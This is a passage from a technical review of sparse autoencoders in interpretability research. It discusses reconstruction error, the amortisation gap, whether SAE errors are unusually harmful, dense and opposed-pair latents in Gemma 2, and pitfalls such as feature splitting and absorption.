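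Curvature can cause error because any fixed set of active latents spans a flat space, and a curved shape bends away from it. To separate the effects of curvature and dimension, Zaher and colleagues generated 150 artificial shapes with 4 to 16 dimensions and trained SAEs on them with 32 active latents. Among shapes with at least seven dimensions, intrinsic dimension alone explained 82% of the variation in how quickly the error fell as SAE width increased, while curvature alone explained 9%. Curvature explained 51% of the variation in the error that remained at the greatest width, and intrinsic dimension explained 23%.

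The SAEs reconstructed the flat shapes almost perfectly, but they had 32 active latents for shapes with at most 16 dimensions. The experiment therefore doesn't test a flat signal with more dimensions than there are active latents, the kind Gao and colleagues suspected. Curvature is a second possible source of the constant, and both could be present in the same layer.

The amount of training varied with the width of the released SAEs, so insufficient training of the widest ones may also have flattened some of the curves.

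### Predicting the error from the activation vector

Scaling laws describe only the error's average size. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) studied the error vector itself, $\mathbf{e} = \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}$, in 329 publicly released SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

Their data came from 300 passages of 1,024 tokens each. They dropped roughly the first 200 tokens of each, because SAEs reconstruct early tokens more easily. This left about 247,000 activation vectors. They fit linear regressions on 150,000 of these vectors and scored the regressions on the rest.

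One regression predicts the error's squared length from the activation vector, and the other predicts the error vector itself:

$$\|\mathbf{e}\|_2^2 \approx \mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{x} + c, \qquad \mathbf{e} \approx B\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{c}$$

The length regression explained 70% to 95% of the variance. The vector regression explained 15% to 72%, depending on the SAE. Engels and colleagues call the predicted vector the *linear error* and the rest of $\mathbf{e}$ the *nonlinear error*. If an SAE leaves 20% of the variance unexplained and the regression predicts half of that, the linear and nonlinear errors each account for 10% of the activations' variance.

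The error's length was hardest to predict at the two ends of a model. For SAEs with about 50 active latents, the share explained was low in the first few layers, rose to between 80% and 95% for most of the model, and dropped steeply in the last few layers. In the first few layers of Gemma 2 9B, the token's identity predicted the error's length better than the vector did. In later layers, the vector predicted it much better than the token, the number of active latents, the vector's length or the model's loss did.

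SAEs of different widths also tend to fail on the same tokens. Engels and colleagues found that multiplying a small SAE's squared error on each token by one constant predicted a larger SAE's errors well, although less well as the difference in width grew. Gao and colleagues found that tokens later in a text were harder to reconstruct in GPT-2 Small, perhaps because they carry more features.

At layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, wider dictionaries with the same L0 had less linear error but about the same amount of nonlinear error. The same pattern appeared on individual tokens in a small sample from layer 20. If it continues at larger widths, widening the dictionary will never remove the nonlinear error.

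That result may be specific to those middle layers. At layers 5 and 19 of the smaller model and layers 9 and 31 of the larger one, the nonlinear error fell somewhat as dictionaries widened, though few SAEs were available there. Allowing more active latents also reduced it.

### Does linear error mean dense signals?

Engels and colleagues propose a model of activation vectors with a sparse part and a dense part. An SAE with $m$ latents learns only the $m$ most common of $n$ sparse features, so its error has three sources:

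$$\mathbf{e} = \text{Dense}(\mathbf{x}) + \text{Introduced}(\mathbf{x}) + \sum_{i > m} w_i\,\mathbf{y}_i$$

The sum covers the missing features, each with a strength $w_i$ and a direction $\mathbf{y}_i$. Introduced error arises when the autoencoder represents the features it has learned inaccurately. Engels and colleagues hypothesise that the dense part and the missing features make up most of the linear error, and that introduced error makes up most of the nonlinear error.

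But linear predictability cannot separate a dense signal from a missing sparse feature. Suppose an activation vector contains two features with perpendicular unit directions, $\mathbf{x} = w_1\mathbf{y}_1 + w_2\mathbf{y}_2$, and the SAE has a perfect latent for the first and none for the second. The error is then

$$\mathbf{e} = w_2\,\mathbf{y}_2 = (\mathbf{y}_2\mathbf{y}_2^\top)\,\mathbf{x}$$

This is an exact linear function of $\mathbf{x}$ whether the second feature is active on every token or on one in 10,000. The regression can show that a direction is missing, but not how often it is active.

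The case for a dense part of the error rests on extrapolation. Engels and colleagues fitted a power law plus a constant to the total error at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, and a horizontal line to the nonlinear error. The first curve levels off above the line. If both trends continue, some linear error will remain at any autoencoder width, which they attribute to dense signals. This assumes that the constant still holds at widths far beyond those tested, which is in doubt.

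The length regression suggests that the error also contains sparse features. If a vector is a sum of perpendicular features, with unit directions $\mathbf{y}_i$, that are each either off or on at a fixed strength $s_i$, its squared length is the sum of $s_i^2$ over the active features. A linear probe with $\mathbf{a} = \sum_i s_i\mathbf{y}_i$ predicts this exactly. A linear probe cannot predict the squared length of a Gaussian signal $\mathbf{g}$ centred on zero at all, because $\mathbf{g}$ and $-\mathbf{g}$ have the same length but give opposite predictions.

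Engels and colleagues argue that the error's length is predictable because of features the SAE has not yet learned. This is plausible, but their probe takes the whole activation vector as input, not just the error. If SAEs make larger errors on computer code, for example, the probe could predict the error's length from a feature that marks code, whatever the error contained.

*Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) provides more direct evidence of missing sparse features. It tested SAEs specialised in clinical text on Gemma 2 9B. They left a smaller error than the general-purpose SAEs from Gemma Scope, and less of it was linearly predictable. A specialised dictionary can evidently learn structure that a general one leaves out. But narrower text may also be easier to compress in other ways, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the original linear error was sparse.

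The other half of the hypothesis, that introduced error is nonlinear, is also only partly right. In the earlier example with three directions in a plane, the reconstruction was half of the activation vector when two features were active, so the error was $\mathbf{x}/2$, a linear function of the input. When only one feature was active, the error was zero. Such errors are linear in some regions and change from one region to another, so a single regression can predict part of them.

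Gemma Scope reconstructions are about 10% shorter than the original vectors. If every vector shrank by the same factor, the linear error would point in the same direction as $\mathbf{x}$. Engels and colleagues found a cosine similarity of about 0.5 between the two, so uniform shrinkage can't be the whole explanation. The latents could still each be too weak by a different amount.

They also tested the decomposition on data where they knew the components of the error. They used an SAE's own output as the input, so that the features were known, and removed part of the dictionary. They then added Gaussian noise to the input to simulate a dense signal, and noise to the output to simulate introduced error. The estimated dense part had a correlation of 0.98 with the input noise, and the estimated introduced error had a correlation of 0.90 with the output noise.

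The task is easier in this check than in a language model, because the noise added to the output is independent of the input and no regression can predict it, whereas an encoder's real errors depend on the input.

The method failed on another synthetic dataset, in which each vector combined about 100 of 100,000 random directions in 4,000 dimensions. The researchers simulated an incomplete SAE by leaving out some directions, and added no noise. The reconstruction and the linear prediction should together have explained the same share of the variance however many directions were missing, but the share dipped when an intermediate number were missing. With so many overlapping directions, a linear readout of a missing feature also picks up the others, so missing sparse features can produce nonlinear error too. Engels and colleagues suggest that random directions are a poor imitation of a language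 model's features. That may be true, but then the decomposition depends on how the real features are arranged.

### How the linear and nonlinear errors differ

If the two errors come from different sources, they should behave differently in other tests. Engels and colleagues chose an SAE for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B whose linear and nonlinear errors were about equally large, and trained a new SAE on each error. The new SAEs left unexplained 54% of the variance of the linear error and 59% of the variance of the nonlinear error.

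Latents from the linear error were also slightly easier to interpret. A language model wrote an explanation of each latent from examples and then used it to predict which other texts would activate the latent. Its predictions were about five percentage points more accurate for latents from the linear error.

Both differences are in the expected direction but small. If the linear error were mostly ordinary sparse features and the nonlinear error mostly noise, we'd expect a gap much larger than five points. An SAE trained on the linear error still missed more than half of it, possibly because the error's features are rare or because part of it is dense.

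The linear and nonlinear errors differed more clearly in how well their lengths could be predicted from the activation vector. For nearly all the SAEs, the nonlinear error's length was notably harder to predict. This fits the idea that the nonlinear error contains fewer unlearned features.

The nonlinear error still affects the model's performance. Engels and colleagues inserted the SAE's reconstruction with either the linear or the nonlinear error added back, and measured how much of the lost performance returned. Each part restored performance roughly in proportion to its size, though the linear error may have restored slightly more for its size.

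Regressions on the SAE outputs for earlier parts of the model (the previous layer's residual stream and the attention and feed-forward outputs) explained 6% to 10% of the total error at layer 20 and 4% to 14% of the nonlinear error. The layer-20 SAE's own output predicted about half of the nonlinear error, but that figure is hard to interpret because the nonlinear error is partly calculated from that output.

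### Encoder failure and dictionary failure

An SAE can fail because its dictionary lacks the right directions, or because its encoder uses the right directions badly. The amortisation gap, introduced earlier, measures the encoder's share of the failure. For a fixed dictionary, it is the average difference between the loss with the encoder's code and the loss with the best possible code:

$$\text{gap} = \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{x}}\Big[\ell\big(\mathbf{x}, f(\mathbf{x})\big) - \min_{\mathbf{z}}\,\ell(\mathbf{x}, \mathbf{z})\Big]$$

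Here $f$ is the encoder, and the minimum runs over all codes that the sparsity rule allows. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) explains that the gap is zero only if the encoder is flexible enough and trained well enough to find an optimal code for every activation vector.

Engels and colleagues kept the Gemma Scope dictionaries at layer 20 but replaced the encoder with *gradient pursuit*, a search that builds a separate code for each vector. The search used the same number of active latents on each token as the original encoder. It reduced the total unexplained variance by 3% to 5% and left the nonlinear error almost unchanged. They suspect it mostly corrected easy linear mistakes such as shrinkage.

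A bad choice of code is therefore unlikely to explain most of the error, at least with these dictionaries. Gradient pursuit is greedy and may miss the best code, so the true gap could be larger. But if the encoder were making large mistakes with a good dictionary, a reasonable search should have found more to correct.

*Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also found a modest gap. It studied SAEs whose dictionary directions each use only a few of the activation vector's entries. In one of these SAEs, the encoder and a search method called *orthogonal matching pursuit* chose about 82% of the same latents. The search then calculated the best activations for its chosen latents, which lowered the relative error by 0.024. For an ordinary SAE, the search was about 11,000 times slower than the encoder.

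The size of the gap may also depend on the data. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (2026) notes that the gap can be small on inputs similar to the training data. An SAE that seems to encode ordinary text well could therefore do worse on unusual text.

A small gap doesn't mean the encoder is harmless, because training fits the encoder and the dictionary together. A weak encoder can lead to a poor dictionary, and replacing the encoder afterwards won't repair it. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) found this in experiments with known features, measuring success by the average correlation between the true and recovered features. Once the data had enough dimensions for recovery to be possible in theory, a method that searched for each input's code separately recovered the features almost perfectly. SAEs scored between 0.2 and 0.5, however many dimensions the data had.

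Those experiments then applied the search to the SAE's finished dictionary, but this still did much worse than a method that had learned its own dictionary through search. By that point, the main obstacle was the dictionary. Gradient pursuit may therefore have failed to reduce nonlinear error in Gemma 2 for at least two reasons. The model may contain signals that no sparse dictionary captures, or training with a weak encoder may have given the dictionary the wrong directions.

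To tell them apart, researchers would need to train a dictionary on a language model's activations with a stronger encoder from the start, then measure the nonlinear error again. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe one such encoder method from 2026, *locally amortised inference*, which tries to make a shared encoder better approximate a separate search for each input. They caution that a closer match to the search doesn't show that the resulting codes correspond to the intended features.

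*From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) suggests that inadequate encoders might also explain why separately trained SAEs learn different latents. If so, better encoders should reduce the error and make the latents more consistent across training runs.

### The dispute over unusually harmful errors

In 2024, Wes Gurnee reported that replacing an activation vector with its SAE reconstruction changed a model's predictions much more than moving the vector the same distance in a random direction. Gurnee called the errors "pathological". If SAE errors are unusually harmful, a reconstruction with a small error could still seriously damage the model's computation.

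The comparison depends on the type of random noise used. Gurnee used isotropic noise, but activation vectors vary much more in some directions than in others, and a model may be most sensitive to the directions it uses most.

For small changes, the effect on the model's predictions is approximately $\tfrac12\boldsymbol{\delta}^\top G\,\boldsymbol{\delta}$, where $\boldsymbol{\delta}$ is the change to the activation vector and $G$ is a matrix that describes the model's sensitivity to each direction. Let $C$ be the covariance matrix of the activation vectors and $d$ their number of dimensions. Noise with covariance $C$ then has a larger effect than isotropic noise of the same average squared length by a factor of

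$$\frac{d\,\operatorname{tr}(GC)}{\operatorname{tr}(G)\,\operatorname{tr}(C)}$$

where $\operatorname{tr}$ is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Suppose that 10 out of 100 directions hold 90% of the variance, and that the model is 10 times as sensitive to those as to the others. The factor is then 4.8. An error spread across directions in the same way as ordinary activations would look almost five times as harmful as isotropic noise, even though there was nothing unusual about it.

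Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, found that isotropic noise affects GPT-2 much less than noise that matches the mean and covariance of real activations. But they moved each activation vector towards a randomly generated one, which also subtracted part of the original vector. Removing information that the model was using could itself change the predictions.

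Lee and Heimersheim corrected this in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) by moving each vector in the direction of the difference between two other vectors. In one version, they drew those two vectors from a normal distribution with the same covariance as real activations. In the other, they used two real activation vectors from unrelated text.

A replication on about two million tokens confirmed Gurnee's result that SAE reconstructions change GPT-2's predictions significantly more than isotropic noise of the same size. Most of the difference disappeared with the new baselines. At layer 6, SAE errors had nearly the same average effect as noise with a matching covariance, for SAEs with several values of L0.

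PC1 is unlikely to explain the effect of the generated noise in GPT-2. It dominates the variance there, so noise with a matching covariance might point mostly along PC1, which SAEs usually reconstruct well. But differences between real vectors had almost the same effect, even though most of GPT-2's massive activations are on the first token and a random pair of tokens from 128-token texts includes a first token less than 2% of the time.

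Engels and colleagues slightly overstate this work's findings when they say that the effect disappears with the better baseline, because Lee and Heimersheim found considerable variation between layers, which they did not explain. They also tested only GPT-2 Small and mostly compared averages, so they could have missed a minority of unusually harmful errors.

The new baseline shows that an SAE error disrupts the model about as much as an equally large difference between ordinary activation vectors. The model uses the information in such differences, so the errors aren't harmless. This agrees with Engels and colleagues' finding that both parts of the error affect the model's loss.

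Besides having the wrong size and direction, reconstructions may lack the stability of real activations. Small changes to a real activation vector often have little effect on GPT-2's predictions, a pattern researchers call a *plateau*. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) combined SAE latents into artificial vectors with realistic statistics and found that these vectors had no plateaus.

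An SAE can disrupt the model's predictions less without reconstructing its activations more accurately. *End-to-end* SAEs are trained to preserve the model's final predictions as well as, or instead of, the activation vector. Lee and Heimersheim found that moving GPT-2's activations a short distance along these SAEs' error directions had little effect on its predictions, but the effect rose sharply beyond a distance of about 50, compared with an average distance of about 82 between two real activation vectors at that layer. Training had apparently moved the errors into directions in which only large changes affect the predictions much.

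## Latents that are active on a large share of tokens

SAEs capture some dense signals in latents rather than leaving them all in the reconstruction error. These *dense latents* are active on more than 10% of tokens, even though the method is designed to produce rare, specific ones. People usually struggle to interpret dense latents from the tokens that activate them, and automatic labels can be badly wrong. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) describes a latent that was labelled as references to climate change but was active on over 96% of tokens.

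Researchers disagree about where dense latents come from. The latents could be an artefact of training that lowers reconstruction error but corresponds to nothing in the model, or they could record a signal that the model really carries on a large share of tokens. The answer matters because some developers now train SAEs to have no dense latents.

### Removing the dense directions

Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) tested the two explanations in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*. They trained a TopK SAE on layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, the model's last layer. They then removed the subspace spanned by its dense latents from every activation vector and trained a new SAE on what was left. For comparison, they trained a third SAE after instead removing the subspace spanned by an equal number of non-dense latents.

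Almost no new dense latents appeared in the remaining directions, although they should have if training produced them regardless of the data. The SAE in the comparison still learned many dense latents. Both results held for dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 latents. More training did not get rid of dense latents, whose number stayed the same after about the first 100,000 steps.

This is good evidence that dense latents depend on something specific in the activations, but weaker evidence that each one represents a single dense feature. Suppose 200 features occur independently, each on one token in 1,000, and all point slightly towards a common direction. At least one of them would be active on 18% of tokens, so a latent along that direction could be dense even though every feature is rare. Removing the direction would also prevent the latent from coming back. Another weakness is that the comparison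 matched the number of latents removed rather than the amount of variance, and dense latents probably account for much more variance than the same number of ordinary ones.

### Why dense latents come in opposed pairs

Most dense latents have a partner that points in almost exactly the opposite direction. Because activations can't be negative, an SAE needs either such a pair or a low enough offset to reproduce a signal that varies along a line. The pair usually takes less total activation. Let $a$ be the signal's amount on a token and $b$ the offset along the line. With a single latent, $b$ can be no higher than the smallest value of $a$, so the average activation is at least

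$$\mathbb{E}[a] - \min a$$

A pair of opposed latents can put the offset $b$ anywhere. One latent covers values of $a$ above $b$ and the other covers those below, so their average total activation is $\mathbb{E}|a - b|$, which is smallest when $b$ is the median of $a$. For values spread evenly between −1 and 1, a single latent needs an average activation of 1 and a pair needs only 0.5, so an L1 penalty favours the pair.

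The second latent becomes unnecessary if more than half of all tokens share the smallest value, because the median then equals the minimum. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) derives this threshold for weak penalties, under which a signal active on less than half of tokens gets one latent and a denser one gets two. It also proves that data along a single line never needs a third latent, even if some values form a distant cluster. Each latent in a pair is active on at most half of tokens, which matches the 10% to 50% typical of dense latents. The latents in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* that are active on over 90% of tokens don't fit this pattern.

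Dorrell's derivation assumes an L1 penalty, but Sun and colleagues found pairs in JumpReLU and TopK SAEs, which don't penalize activation size. A threshold can favor pairs without that penalty. Suppose the signal follows a standard normal distribution, and a pair of latents ignores every value between −0.5 and 0.5. One or the other is then active on 62% of tokens, and together they miss only 3% of the signal's variance. A single latent active equally often has to replace the lowest 38% of values with one constant, which leaves 12% of the variance unexplained. For the same L0, the pair is more accurate because the values it ignores are close to the offset.

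To measure pairing, Sun and colleagues gave each latent $i$ the score

$$s_i = \max_{j \neq i}\;\cos\big(\mathbf{e}_i, \mathbf{e}_j\big)\,\cos\big(\mathbf{d}_i, \mathbf{d}_j\big)$$

where $\mathbf{e}$ is a latent's encoder direction and $\mathbf{d}$ its decoder direction. The score is close to 1 if both cosines are close to −1. (Two identical latents would also score 1, but Sun and colleagues found none.) Most latents active on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9, which requires both cosines to be stronger than 0.9 in size. The score also rose with density in a TopK SAE for GPT-2 and in two other SAEs for Gemma 2 2B. According to *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, an earlier workshop paper, the two latents in a pair are never active on the same token.

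So the line exists in the activations, but the method splits it into two latents. Results from SAEs that allow negative activations support this. *AbsTopK* (2025) keeps the activations with the largest absolute values, so one latent can represent both ends of a line. Dorrell notes that the opposed pairs disappear in such SAEs. In a toy experiment with pairs of opposite features that never occurred together, the SAE in *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) needed half as many latents as one restricted to non-negative activations.

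### Six kinds of dense latent

Sun and colleagues then investigated what dense latents represent. They examined one SAE from the Gemma Scope collection for each layer of Gemma 2 2B, each with about 16,000 latents. They defined six classes of dense latents, with an automatic test for each class.

| Class | Test for membership | Where it is common |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Rank correlation above 0.4, in either direction, with the distance from a text boundary | Before layer 10 for sentences and paragraphs, all layers for the whole text |
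| Context-binding | More than 75% of changes caused by steering go the intended way | Middle layers |
| Nullspace | More than 20% of the encoder direction's length lies where the model's output is least sensitive | Last layers |
| Alphabet | At least 90 of the 100 most promoted or most suppressed tokens start with the same character | Last layer |
| Meaningful-word | Word type predicts activation with an AUC above 0.75 | Early layers |
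| PC1 | Cosine similarity above 0.75 with PC1 | Not tied to one part of the model |

The cutoffs were chosen to give an overview, and the tests weren't expected to be perfect. A few latents passed two tests, most often the ones for sentence and paragraph position.

Sun and colleagues measured how much of each latent's direction was present in the activation vector across 5,000 texts of 1,024 tokens each. They compared this with the token's distance from the last full stop, the last line break and the start of the text. For each distance, some latents showed a clearly stronger relationship than the rest. The latents linked to line breaks did not respond to breaks inserted only for formatting, so they seem to track real paragraphs. A model can use information about position on any token, for example to predict whether a full stop comes next.

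**Word type.** In 10,000 grammatically labeled sentences, many dense latents in early layers distinguished nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs from all other tokens with an AUC of about 0.8. Single categories such as verbs predicted the activations less well. Because an AUC of 0.8 is far from perfect, "word type" only roughly describes what the latents respond to.

*Antipodal Pairing and Mechanistic Signals in Dense SAE Latents*, another workshop paper, reported that dense latents align with the directions of most variance, but the later study found this to be only partly true. One opposed pair consistently reconstructed most of the first principal component (PC1), while the other dense latents had little of their length in even the top five components. Changing the SAE's width or L0 neither removed the PC1 pair nor added many similar latents. Delisle and Tan found that in models where PC1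 is more dominant, SAEs instead reconstruct it from dozens of partly aligned latents.

### Latents whose meaning depends on the text

Some dense latents in the middle layers stay active over long stretches of text, but what they respond to changes from one text to the next. A pair at layer 12 seemed to separate facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Sun and colleagues suggest that such directions work like registers, tracking the current topic instead of representing a fixed concept.

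To test this, they gave Gemma 2 2B a passage of at least 400 tokens and recorded which phrases activated each latent in a pair. The model then continued the passage three times, once normally and once steered towards each latent. They steered by removing the pair's existing signal and adding the chosen latent's direction at twice its earlier activation in that passage. Another language model judged which latent's phrases each continuation was closer to, or whether this was unclear.

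They counted how often steering changed the verdict and how often the change was in the intended direction. If steering only added noise, we'd expect about half of the changes to go in each direction. For two of the pairs they describe in detail, 76.5% and 81.5% of the changes went in the intended direction.

The judge's verdicts also depended heavily on where the example phrases came from. For the 11 best pairs, 2% to 5% of verdicts were unclear when the phrases came from the same passage, compared with 53% to 80% when they came from other passages. A latent with one fixed meaning should have produced continuations that resembled its examples, whichever text the examples came from.

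However, a latent's meaning could be fixed but too abstract for the judge to recognise. A latent for "the main subject of this passage", for instance, would activate on casinos in one text and on healthcare in another, and a continuation about casinos would look nothing like the healthcare examples. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule this out. Either way, someone who labels the latent from a few examples in one text will get the label wrong. A language model given phrases from a single text explained one of these latents as mentions of the band Greta Van Fleet. Given phrases from several texts, it produced vague explanations, such as "Lists or enumerations of related items or concepts".

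### Latents that control the output

At the end of the model, many dense latents help shape the prediction. The model multiplies its final activation vector by the *unembedding matrix* to get a score for every possible next token. The directions that barely affect these scores form an approximate *nullspace*, which Sun and colleagues took to be the 10 directions with the least effect. At layer 25, only 0.4% of all latents had more than 20% of their encoder direction's length in this nullspace, but 75% of those latents were dense, and these dense latents made up 40% of all dense latents in the layer.

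A model can still use these directions to control how confident it is. Before the unembedding, a normalisation step divides the vector by a measure of its length. Split the vector into a part $\mathbf{u}$ that affects the scores and a perpendicular part $\mathbf{n}$ in the nullspace. Leaving aside the normalisation's learned weights, the scores are proportional to

$$\frac{W_U\,\mathbf{u}}{\sqrt{\|\mathbf{u}\|^2 + \|\mathbf{n}\|^2}}$$

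where $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix. If $\mathbf{n}$ grows from zero until the whole vector is twice as long, every score is halved. With two candidate tokens whose scores differ by 2, the probabilities change from 88% and 12% to 73% and 27%. The ranking stays the same, but the prediction has a higher *entropy*, meaning that it is more spread out.

One pair of nullspace latents seems to affect the entropy of the model's predictions by changing the vector's length. The pair's activation correlated strongly with entropy, and removing its direction lowered entropy. This effect was much smaller when Sun and colleagues held the normalisation factor fixed, as expected if the pair works through the vector's length. Some other nullspace latents had almost no effect on entropy, so the class probably includes latents with different roles.

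*Alphabet latents* raise or lower the scores of many tokens that start with the same letter. Layer 25 has 114 of them, and the 21 that are dense make up 20% of that layer's dense latents. One is active on 16% of tokens, and 98 of the 100 tokens it affects most start with "r". Others are much more specific, such as one for tokens that start with "br", which is active on only 0.6% of tokens. This suggests that density partly depends on how finely the SAE divides a signal.

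### How dense latents change with depth

In Gemma 2 2B, the share of latents that are dense hardly changes from layer 5 to layer 23, then rises in the last two layers. In the first five layers, the number of latents active on just over 5% or 10% of tokens jumps at some layers, mostly because of latents for word types. Sun and colleagues attribute these jumps to chance differences between SAEs, because the jumps don't appear among latents active on more than 20% of tokens.

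The directions of dense latents also change across layers. Sun and colleagues took the subspace spanned by the latents active on more than 20% of tokens at each layer and measured the angles between these subspaces. Layers 0 to 4 largely share one subspace, and layers 10 to 22 share another. The last few layers differ from both, which is consistent with nullspace and alphabet latents appearing there. Subspaces spanned by 100 random ordinary latents were almost perpendicular from layer to layer, so the overlap is specific to dense latents.

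The rise in dense latents at the last layer takes up a noticeable part of an SAE's L0. If 21 alphabet latents are 20% of the dense latents at layer 25, there are about 105 dense latents in total, less than 1% of the dictionary. Each is active on more than 10% of tokens, so together they add more than 10 to L0. In an SAE with an L0 of 50, that would be over a fifth of the latents active on an average token. This leaves less room for sparse features, although we don't know how much of the variance the dense latents explain.

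The rise also limits what we can conclude from the retraining experiment, because Sun and colleagues ran it only at layer 25, where many dense latents relate to the model's output. Dense latents in the middle layers, such as those that seem to track topics, might respond differently.

### What remains unexplained

Sun and colleagues explained fewer than half of the dense latents they found. They suspect that some of the rest are noisy mixtures of sparse features, like the hypothetical 200 features above, but they have no test that distinguishes these mixtures from truly dense features.

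Even when a signal is truly dense, the latents may span the right subspace without pointing along the directions the model uses. Several dense latents are often active together, so other combinations of directions can reconstruct the signal equally well. *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* found that SAEs trained from different random seeds agreed on the dense subspace but not on the individual latents. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report a similar pattern for irreproducible latents in general in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. Some latents could therefore be hard to interpret because each one mixes several dense features.

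Some independent evidence suggests that dense latents can be meaningful. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), Brian Chen and Joshua Batson examined the 10 densest latents of a *cross-layer transcoder* with 30 million latents. A transcoder resembles an SAE, but it predicts the output of the model's feed-forward blocks instead of reconstructing its own input. They found plausible interpretations for six of the 10, and many of the dense latents concerned tokenisation or grammar. The densest responded to content words, much like the meaningful-word latents in Gemma, and others responded to line breaks, commas and places where a sentence could end.

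They were surprised to find these latents, because a dictionary that large has room to split them into sparser ones. They take the latents' existence as a sign that all 10 have some interpretable role, though their note is informal and covers only one dictionary. They found no opposed pairs. The two latents with the most nearly opposite meanings, one for tokens unlikely to end a sentence and one for possible sentence endings, had a cosine similarity of only −0.14. This is consistent with the results for SAEs, because an SAE has to represent both ends of a line in the residual stream, whereas a transcoder's latents represent steps in a computation, which need not have opposites.

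### Training dense latents away

Other researchers have tried to remove dense latents. In a 2025 research update by Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, Rajamanoharan, McDougall and Smith argued that these latents often seem uninterpretable and that the usual sparsity penalty does little to prevent them. L0 depends only on the sum of the latents' frequencies $p_i$, so they added a term that grows with the square of each frequency. In simplified form, the penalty is proportional to

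$$\sum_i \left(p_i + \frac{p_i^2}{p_0}\right)$$

where $p_0$ is the frequency at which the added term becomes as large as the original one. For $p_0 = 0.1$, a latent active on one token in 10,000 costs almost the same as before, while one active on half of all tokens costs 3.0 instead of 0.5.

They tested this on SAEs with about 131,000 latents for the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B. The penalty removed nearly all the high-frequency latents and left the distribution of the others almost unchanged. Reconstruction was slightly worse than for standard JumpReLU SAEs with the same L0, but compared well with TopK SAEs.

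The effect on interpretability depends on how one averages the scores. An SAE that used a small group of uninterpretable latents to reconstruct everything and the rest for specific word pairs would score very well if every latent counted equally. Smith and colleagues therefore weighted each latent's score by how often the latent was active. By this measure, the SAEs with the new penalty usually did better than standard JumpReLU SAEs.

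But the penalty may only hide the problem. In the example with $p_0 = 0.1$, replacing a latent that is active on half of all tokens with five that are each active on 10% reduces the penalty from 3.0 to 1.0, even though L0 stays the same. The five latents could be just as uninterpretable as the original. Rajamanoharan, McDougall and Smith raised this possibility and said they weren't sure that dense latents should be removed. A reader commenting on *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs*, the part of the update that describes the penalty, objected that dense latents might be the axes of a dense subspace, in which case splitting them could raise interpretability scores while making the dictionary a worse description of the model. The reply conceded that something like this was plausible and presented the method as a proof of concept.

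Google still used a version of the penalty in Gemma Scope 2. McDougall and colleagues report that an aggressive setting eliminated every latent active on more than 10% of tokens. They also found that more frequent latents were slightly less interpretable, but they don't separately report how much the penalty worsens reconstruction.

The bell-curve example shows roughly how much variance an SAE misses in a single dense signal when its latents must be sparse. A JumpReLU latent that reads only this signal is active on every value beyond its threshold, so if it can be active on at most 10% of tokens, it covers only the highest or lowest tenth of values. A pair of such latents misses the middle 80% and leaves 35% of the signal's variance unexplained, compared with 3% when each can be active on 31% of tokens. Adding more latents of this kind doesn't help, because none of them can respond to the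 middle values alone. The SAE can explain some of the missing variance with sparse latents that combine the signal with something else, such as a latent for position within computer code, but none of these would show that the model tracks position on every token.

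## What a sparse dictionary can and cannot show about a model

Researchers use SAE latents as evidence about a model in three main ways. They take an inactive latent as a sign that the model lacks particular information. If changing a latent changes the output, they conclude that the model uses it. If the reconstruction error is small, they conclude that the latents match the model's features. All three inferences are sometimes sound, but they can fail even when an SAE reconstructs its input perfectly.

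### When a latent stays inactive

An inactive latent is most informative about a concept when it tracks that concept closely. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, tested an SAE with about 65,000 latents for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B on 113 classification datasets. Classifiers averaged 76.3% accuracy with one latent and 80.0% with five. A single latent is therefore often informative, but it misses many cases.

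One reason is *feature splitting*, where an SAE divides a concept among several latents. For example, an SAE might have one latent for words that start with a capital "S" and another for words that start with a lowercase "s". Someone who looked only at the first latent would wrongly conclude that the model has no information about the first letter of "short".

*Absorption* is harder to notice. Suppose a model has a feature for words that start with "s", with direction $\mathbf{s}$, and another for the word "short", with a perpendicular direction $\mathbf{t}$. Both have strength 1, so the activation vector is $\mathbf{s} + \mathbf{t}$ on "short" and $\mathbf{s}$ on other s-words. An SAE with latents along $\mathbf{s}$ and $\mathbf{t}$ needs both to reconstruct the vector for "short". If the second latent points along $(\mathbf{s} + \mathbf{t})/\sqrt{2}$ instead, it can reconstruct that vector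 by itself. Reconstruction is perfect either way, but the second SAE uses one latent on "short" instead of two, with a total activation of 1.41 instead of 2, so sparsity penalties favour it.

A simple encoder can implement this solution. The s-word latent computes $\text{ReLU}((\mathbf{s} - \mathbf{t})\cdot\mathbf{x})$, which is 1 on other s-words and 0 on "short". A person looking at its most active examples would label it "starts with s", but it is inactive on "short". The activation vector and the reconstruction still contain the first-letter information, but the latent for "short" now carries it. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues studied both splitting and absorption in *A is for Absorption* (2025).

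A latent can also be labelled with a concept even though it is inactive on most examples of that concept. In *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Benson, Yang and Reichstein (2026) trained SAEs on vectors that summarise satellite images of each 10-metre square of land. They counted a latent as aligned with a concept, such as cropland, if it separated that concept from everything else with an AUC of at least 0.65. A latent that is active on just 30% of cropland and never active elsewhere reaches this score.

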